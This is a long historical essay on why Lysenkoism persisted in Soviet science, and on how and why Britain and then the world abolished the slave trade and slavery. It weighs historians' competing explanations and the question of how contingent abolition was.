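Lysenko kept his political protection for years after researchers abroad had discovered things he had declared impossible. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, which made it hard to tell an educated person that heredity has no material basis. American farmers were also growing far more maize by crossing inbred lines, a method that came out of genetics and that Lysenko opposed. Khrushchev admired the results so much that he bought hybrid seed from Iowa in 1955, but he went on protecting Lysenko for another nine years.

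Support from foreign geneticists could backfire. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, describes how Soviet geneticists used the wartime alliance to recruit Western colleagues, who published about fifty articles on the dispute. The botanist Eric Ashby visited Lysenko's laboratory and concluded that his experiments had so far proved nothing. This support helped while the Soviet government wanted good relations with the United States and Britain, but after the Cold War began, the same contacts made geneticists look disloyal. Anton Zhebrak faced a public "court of honour" in 1947 for defending Soviet genetics in the American journal *Science* two years earlier. Rychkov (2021) argues that such appeals to world science made the conflict worse.

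Military competition did more than foreign criticism to protect Soviet science from ideology. Party ideologists had also planned a meeting to condemn relativity and quantum physics, but dropped it because the country needed nuclear weapons. A bomb designed with the wrong physics would fail in front of the leaders who paid for it. Wheat failures are harder to trace to a wrong theory because they are spread across thousands of farms and occur in years when the weather is also bad. The need for the bomb protected physicists, and some of them used their position to help biologists. Genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes in 1956 and 1957. Ichikawa's *Against Lysenko's Hegemony* shows that nuclear development put the effects of radiation on living things, and with them genetics, on the Academy of Sciences' agenda.

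Foreign science made Lysenko's doctrine embarrassing and damaging to keep, though it did not determine when the doctrine ended. Soviet geneticists knew by the 1930s that Lysenko was wrong, but no ruler was willing to listen to them until Khrushchev had gone.

### Lysenko's new defenders

A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and since the early 2000s some Russian writers have tried to restore his reputation. In *Unknown Lysenko* (2014), Lev Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the Institute of General Genetics in Moscow, calls Lysenko a founder of plant developmental biology in Russia. The same year, Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower and former student of Lysenko, published a book that portrays him as a patriot who saved the country from famine, and the Ministry of Culture helped pay for it.

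Russian geneticists and historians responded with many critical articles. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations, for example by claiming that geneticists of the 1920s thought the environment did little more than feed an organism. They also note that Lysenko's recent defenders all studied from Lysenkoist textbooks and began their careers under his followers. This weakens the hope that false theories die with their supporters, because Lysenko's supporters had decades to train new ones. The historian Loren Graham thinks the revival is mainly political, according to MIT Technology Review's *When Biology Meets Ideology* (2016).

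Lysenko's defenders base their main scientific argument on epigenetics, the study of how conditions switch genes on and off without altering the DNA, sometimes with effects on offspring. Open Access Government's *Mendel, Darwin and Lysenko* (2022) calls this defence untenable. Epigenetic changes act on genes, which Lysenko said did not exist, and they do not support even his claims about vernalisation. In thale cress, the plant in which biologists understand the process best, cold silences a gene that blocks flowering. The gene becomes active again in the next generation, so the new plants need their own cold spell.

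## Why did Britain turn against the slave trade, and could it have failed to?

Like the Soviet geneticists, British opponents of the slave trade depended on political events they did not control, and Parliament delayed for almost twenty years before banning the trade in 1807. Historians disagree about why it finally acted. If slavery had become unprofitable, the people who had profited from it were under pressure to change course, somewhat as scientists are when a theory's prediction fails. But if it was still profitable, campaigners had to persuade the country to give up that income, and they might have failed.

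### From Germantown to Westminster

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their meeting of Quakers, a Christian group that rejects violence. Higher meetings received the protest and did nothing, since many Quakers owned slaves. Dissenters kept raising the subject. One of them, Benjamin Lay, had seen slavery in Barbados, and at a Quaker assembly in 1738 he stabbed a hollow book full of red juice to spatter the slave owners with "blood". The Philadelphia Quakers did not ban slave owning among their members until 1776.

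The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the argument survived among Quakers because they had no priests who could declare it unorthodox and because they lived at the edge of the plantation world. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people were usually 5% or 10% of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so Quakers there saw slavery without depending on it. In Barbados, where everyone's living depended on sugar and slavery, Quakers silenced their few dissenters and never became important abolitionists, so Quaker beliefs were evidently not enough on their own.

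Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, argued the case to non-Quakers in pamphlets he sent all over the colonies and England. Rich London Quakers congratulated the American Quakers but at first refused to lobby Parliament, because they did not want to attract attention. They petitioned Parliament in 1783, and in May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. One of the three non-Quakers was Thomas Clarkson, aged 27, who made the campaign his life's work. William Wilberforce led the campaign in the House of Commons.

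The committee campaigned mainly through petitions. In Manchester, manufacturers, clergymen and civic leaders drew one up, put it to a public meeting in January 1788 and left copies in public houses and stationers' shops for people to sign. About two-thirds of the town's eligible men signed. Parliament received more than 100 petitions that year and 519 in 1792, which carried about 390,000 names. The Commons then voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and the French Revolution soon made any popular campaign look dangerous. In 1796 an abolition bill failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70, and Wilberforce complained in his diary that enough supporters to carry it had been at the opera.

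The prime minister, William Pitt, favoured abolition, but his cabinet was divided. He died in January 1806, and the next ministry included several old opponents of the trade. These opponents had not come to power because of abolition, but it was one of the few subjects on which they agreed. The Commons passed the ban by 283 votes to 16 in February 1807, and it became law in March, in the ministry's last days.

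Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to fade once the supply of captives stopped. When it did not, they began in the 1820s to press for emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and removed many of the tiny constituencies that had given the slave owners' allies safe seats. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and one petition, nearly half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August, less than two years after a major revolt in Jamaica. The act freed nearly 800,000 people, though most of them had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending and roughly £25 for each person freed, but paid the freed people nothing.

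### Was slavery still making money?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain turned against the slave trade mainly for economic reasons. In his account, profits from slavery had helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, but the sugar islands went into permanent decline after American independence. Their soil was worn out, their owners were in debt, and they survived by selling sugar at high prices in a protected British market. Manufacturers who wanted free trade therefore turned against a system that had once made them rich. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought it secondary. He wrote that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation," and he gave the same explanation for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807.

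If Williams was right, the value of trade with the islands should have fallen before 1807. In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher argued instead that Britain damaged its own economy under public pressure. His figures show that trade in both directions between Britain and its Caribbean colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s, and its long decline began well after the ban. Britain had also just conquered Trinidad and Demerara, which had rich land and too few workers. The economic historian David Eltis estimated that if the British slave trade had stayed open, it would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1830. The historian David Brion Davis reviewed the dispute, including Eltis's book and Drescher's later work, in The New York Review of Books in 1988.

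But trade figures measure what the islands sold, not what plantation owners kept after wartime taxes and freight. Davis complained that Drescher had not explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were failing. Those people may have been thinking of Barbados and other old colonies rather than the new ones. Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) reopened the case that the islands were in decline before 1807. The price of sugar fell badly in the years just before the ban, and a planter who sold 20% more sugar at a 30% lower price would take in 16% less money.

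A glut might have made politicians less worried about the planters' warnings, and it gave owners in the old islands a reason to want fewer new competitors. But their lobby in London fought abolition to the end. Brown knows of no slave owners in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. This is a problem for Williams's argument, since the owners kept the accounts and should have been the first to notice if profits had disappeared.

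The second half of Williams's argument has held up better. Wright (2020) defends the claim that British industry had once needed slavery but could do without it by the nineteenth century. Farmers could grow cotton efficiently at any scale, and the price of cotton returned to its prewar level after two decades of war, abolition and upheaval in the American South. Wright's evidence suggests that Britain could afford abolition, but doesn't show that it had a reason to want it.

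Eltis proposed a partly economic explanation. In the early eighteenth century, several eminent writers had recommended enslaving British beggars to make them work. By the end of the century, employers had found that people would work for wages if they could spend them on sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth. Forced labour began to look backward as well as cruel. Davis thought a belief in free labour could explain why employers and workers who agreed on little else signed the same petitions. People held this belief even in Manchester, whose mills spun cotton grown by slaves.

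### A use for old opinions

Brown thinks historians have been mistaken to look for the origin of the belief that slavery was wrong. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argued that many people in the eighteenth century already held that belief and did nothing about it. John Locke, the philosopher of natural rights, held shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Brown compares this inaction to eating meat. He eats a good deal of meat himself and told 80,000 Hours that he cannot defend doing so.

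On his account, the quarrel over American independence made slavery useful to argue about. American colonists claimed natural rights, and British writers asked why they should listen to talk of liberty from slave owners. The Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as somebody's fault rather than a normal part of life. If owning slaves disgraced the Americans, Britain could gain credit by opposing it. An English court had helped in 1772 by ruling that a master could not ship James Somerset, an enslaved man who had escaped in London, out of the country against his will. After Britain lost the war in 1783, a brief period of doubt about the empire gave reformers an audience.

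Nearly all the early abolitionists had other motives as well. Evangelical Anglicans wanted to make serious religion respectable, Quakers were trying to hold their community together, and Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think this made them insincere. Members of the public had little to lose by signing a petition, because few people in a town like Nottingham owned a plantation. That is why the campaign drew wide support in Britain but was divisive in America, where slaveholding was more common.

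The three accounts make different predictions, and none of them passes every test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams: slavery was in decline | Colonial trade falls before the bans, and owners give in without much of a fight | Trade grew before 1807, and the owners fought both acts |
| Drescher: the public forced the change | Abolition costs Britain money and follows pressure from the public | The 1807 act came without a petition campaign as large as that of 1792 |
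| Brown: the American crisis gave old opinions a use | The ideas are old, the movement is sudden, and its members have other aims too | It explains the start in the 1780s better than the victories of 1807 and 1833 |

The accounts are easier to combine than the historians' disputes suggest. In his later book *Capitalism and antislavery*, Drescher (1986) argues that for the first time in history the free population, including working men and women, played a decisive part in ending slavery. Davis pointed out that Drescher never shows how their opinions became law, and that Parliament disregarded mass petitions against political rights for Catholics. To explain how opinion became law, we need the ministry of 1806 and the Reform Act. Brown's account explains where the campaign came from, and cheap sugar may explain why the planters' threats had lost some of their force.

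### The Dutch did not organise

The Netherlands is a good test of whether slavery would have ended anyway as countries grew richer and better educated, as many people suspect. It was among the richest and most literate countries in Europe, with busy towns and a large book trade. *The Political Economy of Slavery in the Dutch Empire* describes how deeply it was involved in slavery while it led the world in finance and trade. It abolished its slave trade in 1814 and slavery in its Caribbean colonies in 1863, according to *Fifty years later*, a collection of essays about why the Dutch were so late. It abolished the slave trade under British pressure.

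No mass movement demanded either one. Drescher compared this absence to Sherlock Holmes's clue of the dog that did not bark. *'Shrewd Sirens of Humanity'*, a study of Dutch arguments for slavery between 1789 and 1814, treats it as evidence against Williams, on whose account the advance of capitalism should have produced abolitionists in one of the most capitalist countries in Europe. The Dutch case counts equally against the idea that prosperity makes people kinder to strangers. Brown calls this wishful thinking and notes that the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were also deeply committed to slavery.

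A more careful economic theory is consistent with the Dutch case. The Netherlands was rich, but it had not industrialised, and its economy was stagnating. In Britain, new industries were giving money and confidence to townspeople who owned no slaves and resented the privileges of those who did. If these people made the difference, growth helped by changing who could organise, and the Dutch lacked that kind of growth. Brown thinks this version is too crude but says he would look for a link there. The French occupation of the Netherlands, which ended in 1813, also complicates the comparison because it left the Dutch little room for a campaign of their own.

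### How contingent was it?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill used Brown's work to argue that abolition was contingent, and that without a particular campaign slavery might still be legal and widespread today. He first argued that economic change would not necessarily have ended slavery without the campaign. Sugar cane and cotton were slow to mechanise, and machines did not pick most of the cotton in the American South until after the Second World War. Many enslaved people had never worked in fields. They were servants, sex slaves and craftsmen, and in ancient Greece even bankers and civil servants, and steam engines could not replace them in those roles. MacAskill then argued that the moral change depended heavily on a small group of Quakers.

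In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy notes that MacAskill and Brown mean different things by contingency. Brown stresses the unusual few years after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made during them. The difference matters because a rare moment may give several people the chance to act. Brown told *Asterisk* that if smallpox had killed Clarkson at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

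The lost vote of 1796 shows how easily people can confuse an accident of timing with an accident of outcome. If a few more members had skipped the opera, the Commons might have passed a ban eleven years early, but abolition came anyway. The same doubt applies to the whole movement. Suppose that in any year there is a small chance *p* that an effective campaign begins. The chance that one begins within *n* years is

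$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If *p*, the chance of a campaign starting in any particular year, is 0.5%, the chance of one starting is only 39% within a century and 78% within three. A historian who says that the movement of the 1780s was very unlikely and a critic who says that somebody would have abolished slavery by now could therefore both be right. The delay would still have mattered enormously to the people enslaved in the meantime.

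The formula also fits what Brown says about the later stages. He places most of the luck at the beginning, because from 1787 an antislavery lobby was always waiting for a favourable Parliament. If each year had a 5% chance of bringing one, the chance of at least one in the 46 years to 1833 would be about 91%. Brown thinks some sort of crisis over slavery was to be expected in both Britain and the United States by the early nineteenth century.

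Nobody can measure *p*. As evidence for a low value, 80,000 Hours argues that if abolition had been inevitable, a lasting movement to ban slavery should have arisen more than once in history. This is fair evidence about the thousands of years before 1787, when many slave societies existed and none produced such a movement, but weaker evidence about what would have happened afterwards. The British campaign spread so far that no Dutch or Danish movement could later arise independently, as one might have in 1850. Newspapers, cheap print and wider voting could also have raised *p* a good deal. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, although Quakers there and in London were in constant touch.

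Sauer's *Moral Teleology* gives a reason to expect that Britain would have had a second chance to turn against the slave trade. Sauer argues that institutions can store and pass on moral gains, so modern societies make modest but real progress without anyone aiming at it. If he is right, nineteenth-century Britain was better placed to start a movement than Rome had been. But institutions can also preserve moral wrongs. Colonial lawmakers had spent two centuries refining the rules for owning human beings, and owners could have gone on refining them.

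Brown told 80,000 Hours that the abolitions of the nineteenth century were very unlikely from the standpoint of the eighteenth. He made a weaker claim to *Asterisk* that is easier to defend. He said that today's worldwide agreement against slavery was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it unlikely.

### Rebels, ministers and money

Other critics think MacAskill has the wrong heroes. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that the book celebrates Lay and leaves out Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, and Abraham Lincoln. In Schliesser's reading, the book credits moral change with results that came from revolution, war, politicians and buying out slave owners. *What We Owe the Past* calls MacAskill's understanding of history strangely naive.

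MacAskill had partly answered this in advance. He wrote that a full account would cover the resistance of enslaved people, but that he was looking for the surprising part of the story, and nobody needs an explanation for why slaves resisted. They had resisted in every slave society, whereas a campaign by people who benefited from slavery was new. That is a reasonable way to choose a question, but it does not justify the lesson he draws from the answer. A cause can be necessary even if it is always present, as oxygen is for fire, and an investigator who ignores it for that reason will misjudge what could have prevented the outcome.

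Schliesser is right that the British acts needed politicians and money. The ban of 1807 needed a ministry that lasted about a year, and emancipation needed a reformed Parliament and £20 million. This is stronger evidence against the idea that moral eccentrics change the world than against the idea that abolition was contingent. If abolition depended on Pitt's death and on an electoral reform that had nothing to do with slavery, it depended on more accidents than MacAskill describes.

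### What philosophers added

Schliesser also says that MacAskill neglects philosophers such as Adam Smith and James Beattie, who attacked slavery in print before any campaign began. Their arguments reached the campaigners. Brown now gives particular importance to Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, whose *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) ridiculed the legal excuses for slavery. One old excuse was that captives taken in a just war owed their lives to their captors. By the second half of the eighteenth century, educated people found it hard to make this argument seriously, and the remaining defence was that slavery made Europeans rich.

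These philosophers helped by removing an excuse for slavery, but they could also be poor guides. Francis Hutcheson of Glasgow argued against inherited slavery, and Benezet quoted him. Hutcheson was also one of the eminent writers who wanted to enslave the idle poor in Britain.

*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, doubts that such arguments move societies at all. Its best example is Jeremy Bentham, who never published his writing against laws that punished sex between men. A reader of the essay replied that conditions may decide which moral views people are able to act on, while arguments still influence what they choose within those limits. The reply fits abolition better than the essay does. The legal and philosophical case against slavery was already very old when it reached people who could use it in the 1780s.

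Clarkson's own conversion shows how these causes worked together. In 1785 the vice-chancellor of Cambridge set a Latin essay competition on whether it is right to enslave people against their will. Clarkson entered to win the prize. He learned most of what he knew about the trade from a printed book by Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher who had gathered the facts from his own reading. Clarkson won, and on the ride to London he could not stop thinking about what he had read. When he looked for a publisher, he met the London Quakers, who already had a network of correspondents in dozens of towns.

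Without that network, the essay would probably have been ignored, as other good arguments had been. The Quakers might have found someone else if the essay had never been written, but perhaps not someone willing to ride thousands of miles to collect evidence. Religion also gave people a weekly meeting, a list of members and a reason to feel guilty, which philosophy rarely does.

### Who felt the pressure?

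The slave trade was deadly for Europeans too, but mostly for employees rather than the merchants who hired them. According to Brown, 40% to 50% of the Europeans whom merchants sent to live on the West African coast died within six months, largely of malaria and yellow fever. Merchants in Liverpool and Bristol hired replacements. The voyages were also deadly for sailors. Defenders of the trade said that it trained seamen for the Royal Navy, but Clarkson used crew lists to show that slave ships lost about a fifth of their men. This was one of the few points in the dispute where someone made a factual prediction that turned out to be wrong. The finding embarrassed the trade's defenders in Parliament, but they moved on to other arguments.

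Cruelty also cost the planters money. In most of the sugar colonies, more enslaved people died than were born, so owners had to keep buying others. As long as ships kept arriving, an owner could work people to death and replace them. The market had not corrected this, but many abolitionists hoped the ban of 1807 would, because owners who could no longer buy newly imported people would have to treat those they held better to protect their own profits.

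After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, owners did not reform as the abolitionists had hoped. Between 1807 and 1834, the enslaved population fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and by 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies, though part of the fall came from an ageing population, since traders had shipped mainly young adults. Owners put more effort into lobbying Parliament, where their allies helped draft the rules meant to restrain them.

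Emancipation finally deprived the owners of their slaves, and taxpayers paid them £20 million in compensation. This was less than half of the official valuation of about £45 million, so the owners lost money, though they recovered some of it through the years of unpaid apprenticeship. Other people had outvoted the owners, who had neither changed their minds nor gone bankrupt.

Abolitionists had promised that free workers would grow sugar more efficiently than slaves, while planters said that free people would refuse the work. Brown thinks the planters were largely right. After 1838 many freed people left the plantations or would not accept the old hours and discipline, and planters in Jamaica, Trinidad and Guiana brought in indentured workers from Africa and India to save their estates. The belief in free labour had helped to win votes for emancipation, much as the belief that bad smells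 caused disease had helped to get London's sewers built. Both reforms were right, but people supported them partly because of a factual mistake.

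## How did the ban on slavery spread across the world?

When Parliament voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies, slavery was still legal in the southern United States, Brazil, Cuba, and much of Africa and Asia. Mauritania became the last country to abolish it, in 1981. Persuasion contributed to many of these abolitions but was rarely the only cause.

| Place | Slavery legally ended | Main means |
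|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 1793–1804 | Revolt, then a war of independence from France |
| British colonies | 1834–1838 | Domestic campaign, revolt, purchase |
| French colonies | 1794, restored 1802, ended again 1848 | Revolutions in Paris, revolt, purchase |
| United States | 1865 | Civil war |
| Cuba | 1886 | Colonial war, then Spanish law |
| Brazil | 1888 | Domestic campaign, mass escapes |
| Zanzibar | 1897 | Treaty, then foreign force |
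| Ethiopia | 1942 | Foreign pressure and war |
| Saudi Arabia | 1962 | Foreign pressure, purchase |
| Mauritania | 1981 | Protests by former slaves, then a military decree |

"Purchase" means that the government paid the owners. Abolition could be undone, as it was in the French colony of Guadeloupe, where Napoleon restored slavery after people had been free for eight years. Treaties appear only once in the table because governments mostly used them against the slave trade, where Britain put most of its effort.

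### A navy that could not search foreign ships

In 1808 the Royal Navy sent two ships to patrol the coast of West Africa. While Britain was fighting Napoleon, it could stop many foreign slave ships under the rules of war, but it lost that right when peace came in 1815. Two years later a British court ruled that the navy could not search a French ship in peacetime without a treaty. A slave trader could therefore avoid being searched by flying the flag of a country that had no such treaty with Britain.

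Britain sought treaties against the slave trade with other countries, and paid Spain £400,000 for one in 1817. The treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands let each side search the other's merchant ships and created mixed courts, with one judge from each country, in ports such as Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, describes their procedure. The officer who had captured a ship handed over its papers and a sworn statement. A registrar asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions, and the judges decided the case from the written file, if possible within twenty days. If they disagreed, an arbitrator from one of the two countries, chosen at random, broke the tie. The court could condemn the ship and free the people on it, but it could not punish the owner or the crew.

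The captives often had to wait on board while the court heard the case. Between 2 and 31 captives died on each of ten Portuguese ships that came before the Freetown court in the second half of 1838.

Courts could also release a captured ship. The navy seized the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives on board, but the court in Rio refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. A British crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The judges there had to release it because the navy had caught it south of the equator, where the treaty arguably still allowed Portuguese subjects to trade in slaves. They wrote to London of their distress at seeing the captives leave on "another miserable voyage across the Atlantic". *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which examines this case and three others, argues that the courts freed people because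 a seizure had been lawful, rather than because the captives had rights of their own.

The treaties also had an obvious loophole. At first a court could condemn a ship only if it had slaves on board, so an empty ship fitted with shackles could wait safely off the coast. In 1835 Spain agreed that a court could condemn a ship for its equipment alone, such as chains, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew could need. Many traders then seem to have switched to the Portuguese flag. In 1839 Britain began seizing Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission, and in 1842 Portugal signed a stricter treaty.

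*Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) treats the whole campaign as a process of error correction. That description fits this part of the campaign well, because naval officers and judges reported each escape to London, where someone had the power to change the rules. But legal doubts could also undo a method that worked. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman, who had commanded the crew that sailed the *Maria da Gloria* to Freetown, burned the storehouses of Spanish slave traders at Gallinas, on the West African coast, with a local chief's help. The trade there dropped sharply. Then a new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, circulated advice that such raids were illegal, one of the traders sued Denman for £180,000, and the trade picked up again. Denman did not win the case until 1848.

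### Warships in Brazilian harbours

Brazil had banned the import of slaves in 1831, but its officials ignored the law so thoroughly that Brazilians still describe an empty gesture as "for the English to see". When Britain's treaty right to search Brazilian ships ran out in 1845, Parliament passed an act that let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships anyway and let British courts try them without a Brazilian judge. In June and July 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports, seized or burned slave ships, and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and enforced it. The number of captives landed by traders fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

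Brazilians had their own reasons to act. Planters owed large debts to the slave merchants, many people feared a revolt by newly arrived Africans, and some blamed slave ships for an epidemic of yellow fever. These reasons probably made the law easier to accept, but most had existed for years, and the law passed within weeks of the attacks.

Britain used similar force in Africa. Kosoko, the king of Lagos, refused to sign a treaty against the slave trade. In December 1851, after a first attack failed, British warships shelled and captured the town and restored his uncle Akitoye, who had promised to end the trade. Britain annexed Lagos ten years later.

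The slave trade to Cuba lasted longest, partly because traders could use the American flag. The United States treated slave trading as piracy, which carried the death penalty, but executed only one man for it. It refused to let the British search its ships until it signed a treaty in 1862, after the southern states had left the Union. Martinez thinks the treaty set off the final suppression of the Cuban trade, which ended in 1867.

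### Abolition by war

In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from ending slavery in the states. Congress hoped the amendment would keep more southern states from leaving the Union. Too few states ratified it, and the Civil War began in April.

Abraham Lincoln went to war to hold the country together. In 1862 he tried to pay the slave states that had stayed in the Union to end slavery. He calculated that 87 days of war spending would cover every enslaved person in those states and the capital, at $400 each, but the states' politicians refused. In January 1863 he declared all slaves in rebel territory free, partly to weaken the enemy. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them escaped from slavery, served in the Union army. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the country in December 1865. About four million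 people were enslaved when the war began, and roughly 700,000 soldiers died in it.

Parliament compensated British slave owners when it voted to end slavery, but owners in the American South lost a war and received nothing. There is little sign that defeat convinced many of them that slavery was wrong. If the South had won its independence, slavery would probably have lasted there for decades more.

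### What the patrols achieved and what they cost

*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts about 9,000 slaving voyages after 1807. Navies and governments opposed to the trade detained fewer than a quarter of the ships, and only one in three of those had captives on board. They freed about 181,000 people, while traders landed 2.8 million as slaves, so about 6% of the total were rescued. This somewhat understates the patrols' success, because the trade to Cuba was legal until 1820 and much of the trade to Brazil was legal until 1830. Counting only the illegal trade would roughly double the share.

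Britain did most of the work of spreading the ban. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the Royal Navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and at the peak more than 14% of its fleet was on antislavery patrol.

It is easy to see why patrols alone were not enough. Suppose a trader spends *C* on a voyage, sells the captives for *R*, and loses everything with probability *q*. The voyage still pays on average if

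$$R > \frac{C}{1-q}.$$

If the British navy catches one slave ship in four, sales from each ship that gets through have to exceed the cost of its voyage by a third for traders to break even. Buyers in Cuba and Brazil were evidently willing to pay that much. A government that closes its own market cuts the revenue, *R*, from every voyage at once, as Brazil did in 1850. The navy's largest effect was probably to push Brazil into doing this. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) credits British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade.

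They also estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly to disease, and that the campaign cost it an average of 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The direct cost to the government was about 0.22%: 0.05% for patrols, diplomacy and courts, 0.09% for the payment to slave owners, and 0.08% in lost customs revenue. That is close to the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the rest is income that Britain gave up when it stopped trading in slaves and let its sugar colonies shrink, although people often quote the 1.8% as though Britain had spent it on the navy. (The items in their list add up to 1.95%, so they may have left lost exports to West Africa, at 0.17%, out of the total.) Giving up that income was a real loss, but giving up profits from a crime is not generous in the same way as paying for a rescue.

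### Sincere policy or cover for power?

Many people in Britain supported the campaign against slavery knowing it would hurt their country's interests, which is the best evidence that Britain was sincere. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties kept out cheaper slave-grown sugar. Britain's searches of suspected slave ships also caused a war scare with the United States in 1841 and soured relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape find hardly any material gain that could explain Britain's actions, since its naval bases in West Africa were far from important sea routes.

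They trace the movement to a core of Protestants outside the Church of England, rather than to a new love of humanity among the British. These Protestants saw slavery as one part of a corruption that endangered English souls. Their three largest groups made up only about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but they got their way because the main parties were often so evenly matched that neither could risk offending them. This explains how a moral policy could last sixty years in a country where most people did not care enough to pay for it.

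French and American critics suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas, and British policy gave them reason to doubt its motives. In 1846 Parliament decided to equalise the sugar duties, so Britain bought more sugar from Cuba and Brazil while its navy tried to stop slave ships from taking captives there. Britain's treatment of the people it rescued looks worse. The 1807 act allowed officials to put them in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to 14 years. Between 1842 and 1863, Britain shipped more than 30,000 of them to its own sugar colonies, where planters wanted workers. Domingues da Silva and colleagues describe all of these moves as involuntary, and officials often decided on them before the captives had left the slave ship.

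But rescuing people was a poor way to get cheap labour. Britain had some control over the fate of 156,000 rescued people, and fewer than a third of them ever worked on its Caribbean export crops. The suspicion that opposing slavery was a cover for other aims fits the period up to the 1860s badly, though it fits the next decades much better.

In 1889 and 1890 the European powers and several other states met in Brussels to agree on measures against the African slave trade. The first measure in their treaty was to build up colonial government in Africa, which made conquest an antislavery policy. Other measures included forts, roads, railways and limits on gun sales to Africans. The host, King Leopold II of Belgium, presented his private colony in the Congo as a humanitarian project. His agents then forced villagers to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing people who brought in too little.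 According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), abolitionism became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action by the great powers.

Colonial governments did end most large-scale slave raiding, and many enslaved people took advantage of the change of rulers to leave. In 1905 and 1906, thousands walked away from their owners around Banamba, in what is now Mali. But the new rulers also wanted labour and order. Britain cited slave raiding to justify conquering northern Nigeria, then discouraged slaves there from leaving their masters and did not fully abolish slavery until 1936. France kept forced labour in its African colonies until 1946. Italy cited Ethiopian slavery as a reason for invading Ethiopia in 1935.

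*In the Cause of Humanity* and Kaufmann and Pape describe different decades and different people. A Baptist who signed a petition in 1833 and a colonial officer in 1900 could both say they opposed slavery, and the officer could say so because people like the Baptist had made it respectable. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that governments should use force sparingly, even for good causes.

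### Forced labour after abolition

Legal abolition did not stop states from enslaving people under another name. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion, not counting concentration camp prisoners. The judges at Nuremberg convicted leading Nazis of using slave labour, and Fritz Sauckel, who had run the programme, was hanged. The Soviet Union, which supplied one of the judges, was itself holding many prisoners in labour camps at the time. Some 18 million people passed through its camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953.

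The most recent global estimate is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, 27.6 million of them in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. It comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, which the human rights group Walk Free produced with two UN agencies. The report counts anyone who cannot refuse or leave an exploitative situation because of threats, violence, deception or similar abuse. Its figures are based on surveys in 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports that forced labour and forced marriage had both risen significantly in five years.

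This total is not comparable to the four million slaves in the Americas around 1800, though some people compare the two and conclude that slavery has grown. The older number covers only legal property on two continents, while the modern one includes forced marriages, which no one in 1800 would have counted as slavery. The world also has about eight times as many people now, and the modern total is roughly one in 160 of them. Abolition removed the owner's right to call on the courts and police for help. That matters a great deal to someone trying to escape, but much coercion is still possible without that right.

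### Why vaccination travelled faster

Smallpox vaccination spread during the same years. The English doctor Edward Jenner published his evidence in 1798, and within about seven years doctors were vaccinating people across Europe and the Americas and in parts of Asia. Napoleon, who had restored slavery in 1802, had his troops vaccinated in 1805 without any British naval pressure, while at war with Britain. His officers could compare vaccinated men with others in the next outbreak, and an army without smallpox was useful to him whatever his enemies did.

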